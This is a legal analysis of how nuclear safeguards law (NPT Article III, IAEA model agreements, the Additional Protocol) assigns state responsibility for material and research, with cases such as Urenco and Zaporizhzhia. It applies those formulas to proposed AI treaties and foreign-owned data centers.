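Each state concludes its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The model is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, which lawyers usually cite as INFCIRC/153. It repeats the formula from Article III(1) and then sets out the procedure. The state divides its nuclear sites into "material balance areas". For each area, the plant's records show how much material should be there, and a physical count shows how much there is. The difference is the "material unaccounted for". The state reports the figures,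 and IAEA inspectors check them with their own measurements.

A small difference between the recorded and measured amounts of material is normal, because measurements are imprecise and plants lose some material in processing. Inspectors have to decide whether the difference is too large for these causes to explain, so they need good records and regular access. The host state can make both a condition of the plant's licence, while the owner's home state cannot send anyone in to count the fuel.

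### How the negotiators arrived at Article III

Article III was one of the last parts of the treaty that the negotiators settled. The first American draft, in August 1965, only asked states to co-operate in applying IAEA or equivalent safeguards, and the first Soviet draft, a month later, did not mention safeguards. The two governments left Article III blank in the identical drafts they presented on 24 August 1967, according to *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980) by the Egyptian diplomat Mohamed Shaker.

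The main obstacle was a dispute over who would inspect. The members of Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, already had their own inspectors and did not want the IAEA's as well. The Soviet Union and the non-aligned states wanted one system for everyone. Several industrial countries also feared that inspections would expose their commercial secrets while their competitors in the nuclear-weapon states were not inspected.

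Within a week, Sweden proposed text for the blank Article III. Its draft would have gradually extended safeguards to the peaceful activities of the nuclear-weapon states, within each state's territory or "territory under its jurisdiction". In that wording, jurisdiction applies to territory. In the final Article III, which the United States and the Soviet Union introduced on 18 January 1968, it applies to activities, and the article also covers activities under a state's control "anywhere". Romania proposed amendments, but the text did not change again before states signed the treaty that July.

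The broad wording suits the NPT's change to safeguards. Earlier agreements had often covered only a particular reactor or fuel delivery, and a state could do as it liked with the rest. According to Shaker, the phrase "all peaceful nuclear activities" was meant to cover every place where a state used nuclear material for peaceful purposes. If the article had applied only to a state's own territory, the state could easily have avoided safeguards by putting a plant somewhere else.

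The negotiators settled the Euratom dispute by letting states conclude safeguards agreements "either individually or together with other States". They paid much less attention to foreign ownership. In the 1960s they worried mostly about governments that might build a bomb, and less about private companies with reactors in several countries.

### When does responsibility for a shipment pass?

Nuclear material often crosses borders. A power company may buy uranium in one country, have it enriched in a second and made into fuel in a third. Paragraph 91 of the model agreement determines which state is responsible for the material during each transfer.

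The exporting state remains responsible for nuclear material until the importing state takes over, which must happen no later than when the material reaches its destination. Within that limit, the two governments choose the handover point, such as the port of loading, the border or the gate of the receiving plant. Exactly one state is therefore responsible for the material at every moment of the journey.

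Under paragraph 91, a state also does not become responsible for material merely because it crosses the state's territory or waters, or because the ship or aircraft carrying it is registered there. This is sensible, since a transit state may have the cargo for only a few hours and has no accounts to compare it with. By contrast, under the American reading of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a ship under a state's flag is a place under that state's jurisdiction.

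Suppose a plant in State C sells 1,000 kilograms of uranium, enriched to 4 percent, to a power company in State E. A ship registered in State G carries it, with a stop at a port in State F. Advance notice is compulsory for more than one "effective kilogram", a unit that gives more weight to material that is closer to weapons grade. For uranium like this, the formula is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment:

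1,000 × 0.04² = 1.6 effective kilograms

State C must therefore notify the IAEA, normally at least two weeks before anyone prepares the uranium for shipping, and identify the point at which State E will take responsibility for it. State E must also notify the IAEA of the delivery, so the IAEA can seal the containers at one end and check them at the other. State C could not avoid giving notice by splitting the cargo into small lots, because shipments to the same state within three months count together.

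If the two governments have chosen the harbour in State E as the hand-over point and the ship disappears halfway, State C is still responsible for the uranium. It must send the IAEA a special report about the loss, as it would after a suspiciously long delay. States F and G are never responsible for the uranium, and neither is State D, even if a company from State D owns it throughout.

The rule works well partly because uranium, unlike the files that make up an AI model, can be in only one place at a time. The rule also depends on the recipient keeping accounts. Article III(2) of the NPT deals with this by forbidding exports to non-nuclear-weapon states unless safeguards will apply to the material there. Exports to nuclear-weapon states have no such condition. The exporter only has to arrange for the IAEA to receive the recipient's confirmation of the transfer within three months, and after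 that the material may drop out of the accounts permanently.

Sweden was unhappy with this exception. Shaker reports that it considered demanding safeguards on its own exports to nuclear-weapon states, but it had also warned that countries with such a policy could lose business to less demanding competitors.

The hand-over rule in paragraph 91 does not cover uranium ore either, because ore is outside the model agreement's definition of nuclear material. Shaker mentions 200 tons of ore that vanished during a sea voyage in November 1968, a loss for which many people blamed Israel. Today the exporter would generally have to report such a cargo to the IAEA if it was going to a non-nuclear-weapon state.

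Shaker also reads the paragraph as confirming that national governments must protect shipments against theft. That reading goes somewhat beyond the text, which assigns responsibility only for the purposes of the safeguards agreement, namely accounting and verification. States dealt with theft in a separate treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in March 1980.

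### Research that a state funds, and research that it only hosts

Accounting for nuclear material cannot reveal work that uses none. For example, engineers can develop a uranium-enrichment centrifuge to an advanced stage before they put any uranium in it. The IAEA began an intensive review of safeguards in 1991, after the discovery that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement. In May 1997 the review led to the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, better known as the Additional Protocol, which a state accepts in addition to its existing safeguards agreement.

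Article 2 of the Additional Protocol has two clauses on research without nuclear material, and they divide it by the state's connection to the work. Article 2.a(i) covers research "carried out anywhere" if it is "funded, specifically authorized or controlled by, or carried out on behalf of" the state. The state must give the IAEA a general description of the research and its location. The clause applies to seven areas:

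- conversion of nuclear material;
- enrichment;
- fuel fabrication;
- reactors;
- critical facilities, which are small test assemblies for studying chain reactions;
- reprocessing of used fuel;
- processing of certain highly radioactive waste.

Article 2.b(i) covers research in the state that is "not funded, specifically authorized or controlled by, or carried out on behalf of" the state. It covers the same information, but only about enrichment, reprocessing and the waste work, which are the areas closest to bomb material. The duty is also weaker, because the state only has to make "every reasonable effort" to provide the information.

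The duty in Article 2.a(i) depends on what the state itself does, wherever the research takes place, while the duty in Article 2.b(i) depends on where the laboratory is. Neither clause makes a state responsible for research abroad merely because one of its companies is doing it.

The state must make its first declaration under both clauses within 180 days of accepting the protocol and update it by 15 May every year. Under the IAEA's non-binding *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), the state should give each project's title, aims and intended use, and the address where the work takes place. A declaration under Article 2.a(i) should also describe the state's connection to the project. If several organizations share the work, the state should list each one separately, including those in other countries.

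Pure science does not count. The IAEA suggests asking whether the research would have a direct application if it succeeded, and whether that application would help develop one of the listed nuclear processes. Measuring reaction rates for a new reprocessing method passes both tests, but similar chemistry for recovering a medical isotope fails the second.

The hardest word to interpret is "controlled", which also caused trouble in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The IAEA lists ownership, funding, administrative control and licensing as examples of state involvement, but it doesn't specify how large a shareholding counts as ownership. It acknowledges that the line between the two clauses is sometimes hard to draw and invites governments to consult it on individual cases.

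Its worked examples, about an imaginary country called Ruritania, are more helpful than the definitions. Ruritania declares a privately funded enrichment study under Article 2.a(i) because a government laboratory does the work. It also declares a reactor program that a ministry and a group of private electricity companies fund jointly, so partial government funding is enough. The university hosting that program also appears under Article 2.b(i), for a reprocessing study with no listed link to the government, so the classification depends on the project rather than the institution.

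In one example, Ruritania's government takes part in a nuclear waste study with Uratopia's atomic energy commission, and the work takes place in Uratopia. Ruritania declares the study under Article 2.a(i) and gives the address of the Uratopian research centre.

The same approach gives clear answers for a parent company in State A and a subsidiary in State B, if both states have accepted the protocol:

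| Research by the subsidiary in State B | State A's duty | State B's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment research that State A's government funds | Declare it | Make every reasonable effort to report it |
| Enrichment research that only the parent funds | None | Make every reasonable effort to report it |
| Enrichment research that the parent funds and State B specifically authorizes | None | Declare it |
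| Reactor research that only the parent funds | None | None |

In the first row, both states report the same project. This does no harm, because the declarations contain descriptions rather than quantities that the IAEA would have to add up, and the IAEA can compare the two accounts of the laboratory. In the last row, nobody has to report anything. The negotiators accepted that gap when they limited Article 2.b(i) to the most sensitive subjects.

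The weaker wording for private research was a compromise. Safeguards on nuclear material had mostly affected an industry that governments already regulated heavily, but the new protocol also covered companies and universities that had never needed a nuclear licence. According to Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, the negotiators faced a choice between a much less effective protocol and a large expansion of national laws over the private sector. They avoided both by using phrases such as "every reasonable effort".

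A side effect of the compromise is that states that regulate less have a lighter duty, although the IAEA knows least about their laboratories. If State B requires a licence for each private enrichment project, it has specifically authorized the work and must declare it. Without a licensing system, it only has to make a reasonable effort to do so. A court might hold that a reasonable effort includes passing a law to collect the information, but the protocol does not explicitly require this.

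Inspection rights are weaker for research than for nuclear material. The IAEA can ask to visit a declared laboratory, normally with 24 hours' notice, but only to resolve a question or an inconsistency in the state's information, and it usually has to give the state a chance to explain first. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means. This exception is particularly useful for research abroad, because State A cannot give access to a laboratory in State B but can hand over the contract, the progress reports and the names of the people it is paying.

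### Urenco's plants in Germany and the Netherlands

Urenco enriches uranium for nuclear power stations. It grew out of a joint project by West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain. According to Shaker, they were the only countries developing the technology together at the end of the 1970s. The British and Dutch governments have long held a third of the shares each, and German energy companies hold the rest. Urenco's European plants are at Gronau in Germany, Almelo in the Netherlands and Capenhurst in England.

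All three plants have the same ultimate owners, but their safeguards duties depend on where they are. Germany and the Netherlands are non-nuclear-weapon states, so Article III(1) makes safeguards compulsory at Gronau and Almelo. Britain is a nuclear-weapon state and has accepted safeguards on its civil nuclear industry only voluntarily, following a promise it made in December 1967. The British government's stake in the company does not exempt the uranium at Gronau from compulsory safeguards.

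The Netherlands must accept safeguards on peaceful nuclear activities "under its control anywhere", and it owns a third of a company that enriches uranium at Capenhurst in England. If that share amounted to control, the Netherlands would have to account to the IAEA for uranium in a British plant.

The Dutch government's one-third share probably does not give it control of Urenco, because it is not enough to run the company against the wishes of the other owners. The Dutch government also has a veto, because the three governments supervise Urenco through a joint committee that decides unanimously. But a veto only allows it to stop activities, and Article III(1) refers to activities "carried out" under a state's control. A government with 90 percent of the shares would find it much harder to deny control, but the treaty does not specify what share between a third and 90 percent would be enough.

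Urenco is a fairly easy test of the host-state rule. It runs its plants through local subsidiaries, so a German company owns Gronau and a Dutch one owns Almelo. Territory and nationality therefore point to the same state. The governments involved are also close allies that agreed on the arrangement in advance. Urenco does show that inspectors can work for decades in plants with owners from several countries without deciding which of them is in charge.

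In Germany and the Netherlands, the host state shares the safeguards work with Euratom, which has its own inspectors and is a party to the safeguards agreement. Shaker explains that this agreement treats the participating states as a single area. A shipment from Gronau to Almelo therefore needs no advance notice to the IAEA, although it crosses a national border, whereas a shipment from Capenhurst comes from outside the area.

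Euratom's version of the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA publishes, also divides the declarations between Euratom and its member states. Euratom reports on uranium mines, stocks of raw uranium and material exempt from safeguards. The member states report on research under Article 2.a(i), and both describe the buildings on nuclear sites. Each reports what it is likely to know, since Euratom keeps the accounts for nuclear material and national ministries know which research they are funding.

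If the Dutch government paid for a project on better centrifuges at Gronau, the project would belong in the Dutch declaration, even though the laboratory is in Germany. The answer is less obvious if Urenco pays for the project from its own profits. The Dutch government's only link to the research is then its third of the shares, and the IAEA's reference to "ownership" does not settle whether that is enough. Declaring the project anyway would be a very small burden for the Netherlands, but if the Dutch government had a duty to prevent the research, it would have good reason to argue that its shareholding is not enough.

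### The occupied plant at Zaporizhzhia

At Gronau and Almelo, the state responsible for the uranium also controls the site. This is not true of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine, Europe's largest, which Russian forces seized in the first weeks of their 2022 invasion and still hold. Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026) explains that the plant's six reactors generate no power but need outside electricity to keep their fuel cool. Energoatom, a Ukrainian state company, owns the plant, but Russia has set up its own company to run it.

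The IAEA treats Zaporizhzhia as a Ukrainian plant and applies safeguards there under its agreement with Ukraine. Its Director General, Rafael Grossi, took this position publicly in October 2022, after Russia had claimed to annex the region and decreed that it was taking over the plant. Article III(1) supports this view, because being on a state's territory is enough to bring nuclear material under that state's safeguards, and occupation does not transfer territory. Ukraine therefore remains responsible for the plant's fuel, even though its officials cannot reach it.

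Russia's control of the plant gives it no duty under Article III(1) to accept safeguards on the fuel. The article's words "under its control anywhere" bind only non-nuclear-weapon states, and Russia is a nuclear-weapon state. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an occupier must not permit forbidden activities in a place it controls.

For the same reason, it matters in practice which state the plant belongs to. If the IAEA accepted Russia's annexation, the plant would be on the territory of a nuclear-weapon state, where safeguards are not compulsory. Russia's voluntary agreement with the IAEA lets it choose which of its facilities to offer for inspection. If physical control had been the test, an army could have removed six reactors' worth of fuel from compulsory safeguards by capturing the plant.

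The hand-over rule in paragraph 91 does not shift responsibility to Russia either, because it applies to material that moves from one state to another, and the fuel has stayed where it was. The rule also assumes that the two governments will agree on the point of transfer. If Russia took the fuel across the border without Ukraine's consent, Ukraine would presumably report a loss rather than an export, but the model agreement has no rule for seizure by another state.

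In practice, the IAEA has to deal with both governments. It has stationed experts at the Zaporizhzhia plant since September 2022, but they can enter only if the Russian forces co-operate. The power supply is the most urgent problem. When the plant lost its last external power line on 25 November 2026, it had to rely on emergency generators for the 28th time since the invasion began, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026).

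The IAEA then negotiated a ninth local ceasefire, which took effect on 5 December. It allowed engineers to work on the northern side of the Dnieper River, across from the plant, while an IAEA team observed. Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026) reports that the repairs restored the connection. Grossi has also asked both sides to help secure diesel deliveries for the generators. The plant had received 100 tonnes by 1 December, reportedly its first delivery since March.

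These arrangements concern safety, which is separate from safeguards, so a ceasefire for repairing a power line doesn't prove that inspectors can count every fuel rod. But it does show how the IAEA separates legal responsibility from physical control. The agency negotiates access with Russia because Russia holds the plant, but does not treat Russia as the state responsible for the fuel.

If Russia kept the inspectors out, Ukraine could still face an unfair accusation of breaching its safeguards agreement, which obliges it to take the steps inspectors need to do their work. Ukraine would have a strong defence of *force majeure*, because a foreign army is a very clear example of an irresistible outside event.

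Paragraph 19 of the model agreement also lets the IAEA's Board of Governors find, without first deciding who is to blame, that the agency is "not able to verify" that nobody has diverted nuclear material. The Board may then report the matter to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

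## How do proposed AI treaties say which companies a state must restrain?

The chemical, biological and nuclear treaties apply "jurisdiction" to different things, such as places, activities and stocks of material. Several proposed AI treaties use the word too, but do not settle what it covers. The most detailed draft requires each state to restrain "any entity within its jurisdiction" but does not specify which companies those are.

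Only one of these texts, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, is a signed treaty. The others are proposals by researchers.

### Borders and jurisdictions

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China halt work towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), potentially for decades. They describe ASI as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They offer the text as an illustration and expect governments to negotiate their own.

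Article I bars each party from developing or deploying ASI "by any means". This ban on the state's own conduct has no geographical limit, like the one that opens the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each party must also prohibit and prevent such development by anyone else "within their borders and jurisdictions".

"Borders" refers to territory, but "jurisdictions" is ambiguous. Lawyers often use the word for a place with its own legal system, as Scher and colleagues do in their commentary when they describe a company in one jurisdiction with chips in another. In that sense it adds little to "borders". It can also mean a state's legal authority, which extends to its nationals abroad. On that reading, a company's home state would have to stop it from developing ASI anywhere.

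The geographical reading is probably the intended one. Under it, a text that refers to "states and jurisdictions", as Article I does for non-parties, can cover Taiwan without taking a position on its status. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but many governments do not recognize it as a state. It is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

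The later articles connect a state to AI work in several other ways:

| Article | What the state must deal with | Link to the state |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Training runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction" | The company or person |
| V | Large groups of chips "within their jurisdiction" | Probably the place where the chips are |
| VIII | Controlled research "within its jurisdiction" | The activity |
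| VIII | Prohibited research by "any entity within its jurisdiction" | The company or person |
| IX | Restricted research by "domestic researchers and organizations" | Residence or nationality |
| X | Inspection of a suspected site | The territory where the site is |

Article X is the clearest of these, because it requires "the nation in which the site is present" to provide access. Article IX is much less clear, because a French engineer who works in Canada could count as a domestic researcher in either country.

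Article IV matters most for companies, and it refers to the company rather than the place where it works. A company formed in State A is arguably within State A's jurisdiction wherever it operates, so the article could cover its foreign branch, which the Chemical Weapons Convention's clause on nationals abroad does not. But "within" also suggests presence. A foreign company can rent chips over a network without having an office or employee in the country where the chips are, and Article IV does not specify whether renting them brings the company within that country's jurisdiction.

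Article II defines twenty terms, including "covered chip cluster", for which it specifies a network speed of 25 gigabits per second, but it does not define "jurisdiction" or "entity". None of the agreement's fifteen articles mentions subsidiaries, parent companies or places of incorporation. Given the ordinary rule on corporate nationality, the natural reading of Article IV leaves restraining a foreign subsidiary to the state where it was formed or where it operates.

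A first draft can fairly leave details to later annexes, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left inspections to separate agreements with the IAEA. But the drafters marked the points that would need an annex, such as the exact definition of an AI chip, and jurisdiction is not among them.

The draft also leaves "control" out of its duties to restrain private actors, which refer only to jurisdiction, even though its commentary quotes the Chemical Weapons Convention's right to inspect any place under another party's "jurisdiction or control". Scher and colleagues do not explain the omission. It would matter most in occupied territory, where an army may hold a data center while its government denies having legal authority there.

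Other versions of the agreement do not solve this problem. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, describes Article I as a ban on permitting others "within their jurisdiction" to work towards ASI, without mentioning borders. A parallel text on a website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the same phrase as Scher and colleagues' version, "any entity within its jurisdiction", but changes some of the procedure. For example, its Article IV lets a state treat an international agency's silence for 30 days as approval of a training run, unless the agency asks for more time, while Scher and colleagues require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

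### Who may own the chips?

Article I is also the only article in the MIRI agreement that uses ownership as a link. Only parties may "own or operate" AI chips and manufacturing equipment that could lead to ASI if unsupervised. Article I of *If Anyone Builds It* has the same rule.

Scher and colleagues clearly don't intend to ban private ownership, although the rule would do so if read literally, because the preamble defines the parties as states. In their commentary on Article V, they explain that large data centers can remain privately owned if the owners accept monitoring, and that owners of smaller groups of chips may have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely.

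"Parties" must therefore include at least some private companies, but Article I has no test for which ones. The test could be where a company was formed, where its main office is, who owns it or where it keeps its chips. These tests give different results for a company from a non-party that owns a data center in a party's territory. The clause's purpose offers some guidance, because the drafters want to deny chips to anyone outside supervision, and a data center in a party's territory would be supervised whoever owned it.

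Article VI restricts sales by the buyer's location, with a presumption against selling AI chips to non-party states or to "entities outside a Party State". A company from a non-party can still rent chips inside a party's territory, where inspectors would monitor their use. The drafters mention banning such rentals as a possible further step.

When chips cross a border, both governments must co-ordinate with the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate, on "routing, custody, and receipt". The agreement has no equivalent of the nuclear rule that makes one state responsible until an agreed hand-over point. If a shipment disappeared at sea, each government could argue that the other was responsible for it.

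### Which training runs count?

A company comes under these rules only if its training run is large enough. The MIRI agreement and an earlier draft by Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, written with Akash Wasil, both ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but treat smaller ones differently:

| Size of the training run | Scher and colleagues | Miotti |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²¹ FLOP | No approval needed | No special rules |
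| 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Regulation and safeguards |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | Regulation and safeguards |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. They chose a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP because they expected models below that level to be safe with 2025 methods. The limit was restrictive, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already used about three times as much.

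They also ban further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had published many of them. Governments cannot stop people from using those models, but they may be able to stop anyone from making major changes to them.

The drafts also count operations differently. Miotti defines a FLOP as a calculation on 32-bit numbers, so a company that trained its model with 16-bit numbers could argue that its calculations did not count. Scher and colleagues avoid this loophole by counting operations in any format.

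The MIRI agreement supports its limits on training with a separate limit on chips. A group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia model, must be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed on 8-bit numbers perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need the following time to reach the lower threshold:

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 633,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

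Chips that no government had to declare would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A company using chips in a member state would therefore need ones that a government had to declare if it wanted to train a banned model in a reasonable time. This makes the vague wording of Article IV less serious, because the state where the chips are must place them under monitoring even if no state accepts that the company is within its jurisdiction.

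Thresholds also remove the need to prove what a company intended, unlike the purpose-based ban in the Biological Weapons Convention. Under Article II of the MIRI agreement, unauthorized development above the limits counts as an attempt to create ASI, whatever the company's stated purpose.

A corporate group could still try to divide the work among its companies, because the limits apply to each run and the agreement has no rule for adding together runs by related companies. Inspectors could refuse to approve a series of runs that looked like one banned project, but only if every company reported its part.

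The reporting duty can leave it unclear which state must report a training run. Each state must report large runs by any entity within its jurisdiction, while the inspectors who approve them must be at the training facility. If a company from State A trains a model in State C, both governments might report the run, or each might expect the other to do so. Article IV also requires a state that "discovers" a run above the limits to report and halt it, but doesn't specify where the run must be. This requirement presumably covers only runs that the state has the power to halt.

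### Research in three countries at once

Scher and colleagues did consider work that crosses borders. Article VIII(4) bans parties from helping with prohibited research, including by funding, hosting or supervising it, or by providing chips. According to the commentary, this is because if a company in one country hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third, each of the three states should be responsible for its part.

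This is a good solution in principle, because no state can excuse itself by pointing to the other two. It also goes further than the Additional Protocol's rule on research abroad, which covers only the state's own involvement. The MIRI draft would require each state to stop private companies from contributing as well.

The text does not clearly require states to stop companies from assisting prohibited research. Paragraph 4 bars "Parties" from assisting it, but the parties are states. Paragraph 3 requires a state to stop companies from doing the research themselves, but not explicitly from funding or hosting it. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by requiring each state to extend the ban on assistance to companies on its territory.

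Article VIII also covers only research, such as work on more efficient training methods or better chips. A company could break the limit in Article IV by using familiar methods on a larger scale. Article IV has no list of forbidden assistance, so the three-country example does not clearly apply to an ordinary training run. Article I's general ban on permitting activities that "materially advance toward ASI" might cover that case.

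If no state restrained a company, Article XII of the MIRI agreement would still let any party take "Protective Actions" against a state "or other actor", whatever the company's nationality or location. These actions include cyber operations and military strikes on AI hardware, and they require credible evidence that someone is trying to build ASI. The drafters present them as a last resort and base them on the right of self-defence, though many governments would dispute that a training run justifies an attack. Article XII permits states to act but does not make any particular state responsible for stopping the company before others consider using force.

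### A duty without a place

Miotti's draft has a simpler central clause, in which each state "undertakes to prohibit" the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above the upper threshold, for civilian or military purposes. The duty depends only on the activity, and the clause does not mention territory, nationality, ownership or control.

Such a broad clause requires every state to prohibit every violation, so in practice no state has a clear reason to act first. A court would also probably limit the duty to activities that each state has the power to regulate. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty normally binds a party for its entire territory, so Miotti's clause would normally apply at least there. The convention does not settle whether the clause also applies to the party's companies abroad.

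The word "jurisdiction" appears only near the end, in Article XI, where each state accepts responsibility for regulating developers who engage in dangerous activities "under said State Party's jurisdiction". Article XI covers national rules that go beyond the treaty, so the phrase may not limit the treaty's central clause. A government that wanted a narrow duty would cite it as evidence that the whole treaty applies only within a state's jurisdiction, while critics would reply that the central clause deliberately has no such limit.

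The duty to report hardware has the same problem. Article V requires states to report the amount and location of "large concentrations of advanced hardware" but does not specify whose. Its clause on outside investigators is clearer because it refers to investigations "within their borders".

Miotti drew on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, so he had models for a more precise clause. The plan behind the treaty may explain why he did not use one. *Taking control* (2023) proposes that the United States and Britain first limit computing power under their own laws, and that the first country to adopt the system then draft a treaty. According to the paper, governments will be able to monitor AI development because only a few data centers are powerful enough for it. If each government begins with the large data centers at home, there is less need for the treaty to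 specify who regulates a company abroad.

### Certifying a country instead of a company

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) largely avoids the question of which state must restrain a given company. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". A country would receive a certificate if its government supervised civilian AI to an agreed minimum standard. Jurisdiction here means a country with its own laws and regulator, so a company is linked to a state mainly by its location.

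Trade restrictions would put pressure on countries without a certificate. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from those countries, and could refuse to sell them specialized chips. The organization could eventually make these restrictions a condition of certification, so that a state would lose its certificate if it kept trading freely with an uncertified one.

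The proposal by Trager and colleagues borrows from the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and controls on money laundering. They give two reasons for leaving oversight of companies to national regulators. Governments with leading AI companies would worry less about their secrets if foreign inspectors did not deal with those companies directly, and a national regulator could respond faster to a violation. Countries with little expertise could ask the international organization to monitor their companies.

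The main legal advantage is that each state acts at its own border. It can refuse a foreign subsidiary's products without having to regulate the subsidiary or send inspectors abroad. The parent company then has a commercial reason to move the work to a certified country, although its home government has not ordered it to.

It is hard to decide where an AI system comes from. Suppose a company from State A, which has no certificate, trains a model in State C, which does have a certificate. State E may import products that use the model if origin depends on where the model was trained, but must refuse them if it depends on the developer's nationality. Customs officers face similar problems with cars made from foreign parts, but a car is assembled in one factory, whereas teams in different countries may train a model in stages.

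Trade restrictions also have less effect on a company that does not sell its model. A developer could train a dangerous system in an uncertified country and use it only for its own research. Export controls on chips would make this harder, but they would not affect chips already in the country. Trager and colleagues also suggest exploring a register of who owns AI chips, which would help governments find the chips. Owning a chip would not by itself make the owner's home state responsible for how others used it.

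Military AI is a larger omission. The proposal excludes systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes, on the ground that arms control would be slower and harder to negotiate. A government could therefore exempt some of a company's work by making it part of a military project.

### Rules for when to stop

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty focuses on when development should stop. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and a colleague, reviews earlier proposals and recommends this treaty. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes its central idea as a pause that takes effect when AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, find the risks unacceptable. Those risks include a loss of human control over AI.

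This approach identifies companies by their activity and the danger it creates. Unlike a fixed limit, it could let the institutes respond to a model that turned out to be more dangerous than its size suggested. But an institute in State A may conclude that a model is too dangerous while the company training it works in State C. The treaty would still need to specify which government must order the company to stop.

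In September, Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, responded to warnings from the heads of technology companies by calling for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. In November, Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argued that rules can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Almost any AI treaty needs auditing, but an auditor can establish that a company exceeded a limit without knowing which state had a duty to prevent it.

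### The treaty that governments have signed

The United States, the European Union and Britain signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI on 5 September 2024 (Deniston and Lanzkron, 2024, *What New Int'l Treaty Means For Global AI Regulation*). The convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than limits on powerful models. Computing's *AI patch-up* describes it as the first legally binding international agreement on AI but notes that it depends heavily on its signatories' commitment.

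Under Article 3 of the convention, a state must apply the convention's rules to AI use by its public authorities and by private companies acting on their behalf. These companies are covered because they work for the government, as with state-funded nuclear research.

For all other companies, the state must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can apply the convention's main rules to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which option it has chosen. Two parties can therefore both comply while treating the same company very differently. Article 3 does not use territory, nationality or ownership to determine which private companies each state must cover.

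The convention's exclusions matter even more for a limit on training. A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, and national defence is outside its scope. It also mostly excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company normally trains a model before anyone can use it, so the convention would rarely require a state to stop a training run, even one by a local company in a local data center.

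## Which state would answer for a foreign-owned data center?

The host state would answer for a foreign-owned data center under nearly every arms-control formula, because the building and the chips are on its territory. It is less certain that the host could prevent a violation, because a large data center can finish a banned training run within days or even hours, and the people who know what the chips are doing may all work for a foreign company.

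### Who owns what

A data center can have several owners. A landlord may lease the site to a company that puts up the building and installs the power and cooling. Another company may own the chips, and the operator that runs the machines may own nothing there. At a data center under construction in New Mexico, for example, Oracle owns the chips but OpenAI is the user, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

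In the data center example, a company from State D owned and operated the whole site in State C. Suppose instead that it owns only the building, while State C's government owns the land, a company from State E owns the chips, and a company from State F operates the site.

Ownership of the land matters least, because a foreign buyer gets property rights under local law but the land remains the host's territory. If State D's company bought the field under its building, State C would still have the same authority over the site.

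Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for peaceful industry, State C alone would have to declare the data center and open it to inspection, as it must for a foreign-owned acetone plant.

The chemical convention also makes a state responsible for weapons and weapons factories that it owns or possesses. An AI treaty could copy this stricter rule for hardware that it banned outright. But State E would not own the chips merely because one of its companies did. If State E's defence ministry bought them, States C and E would both be responsible for them. If the ministry also ran the site, State E would have to receive the inspectors too.

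The biological convention leaves more room to argue that State F is responsible, because "under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere" refers to activities. The operator's work in State C is arguably under State F's jurisdiction, although the drafting history is evidence against that reading. The argument from control is stronger if a contract lets State F's government choose and stop the computations. State C would still be responsible under either argument, because the activity takes place on its territory.

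Article III(1) of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has almost the same wording and leads to the same result. The hand-over rule for nuclear shipments would be a useful addition, because a state would always be responsible for a lost container of chips. The comparison with uranium is weaker once the chips are in place. Inspectors who find all the uranium that should be in a plant know that nobody has diverted any, but even if they find all the chips, a customer abroad may still be using them for a banned training run.

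| Formula | Responsible state if all the foreign owners are private | Additional state if State E's government owns the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical convention, peaceful industry | State C | None |
| Chemical convention, weapons and weapons factories | State C | State E |
| Biological convention, Article IV | State C, and arguably States D, E and F | State E, if it controls the work |
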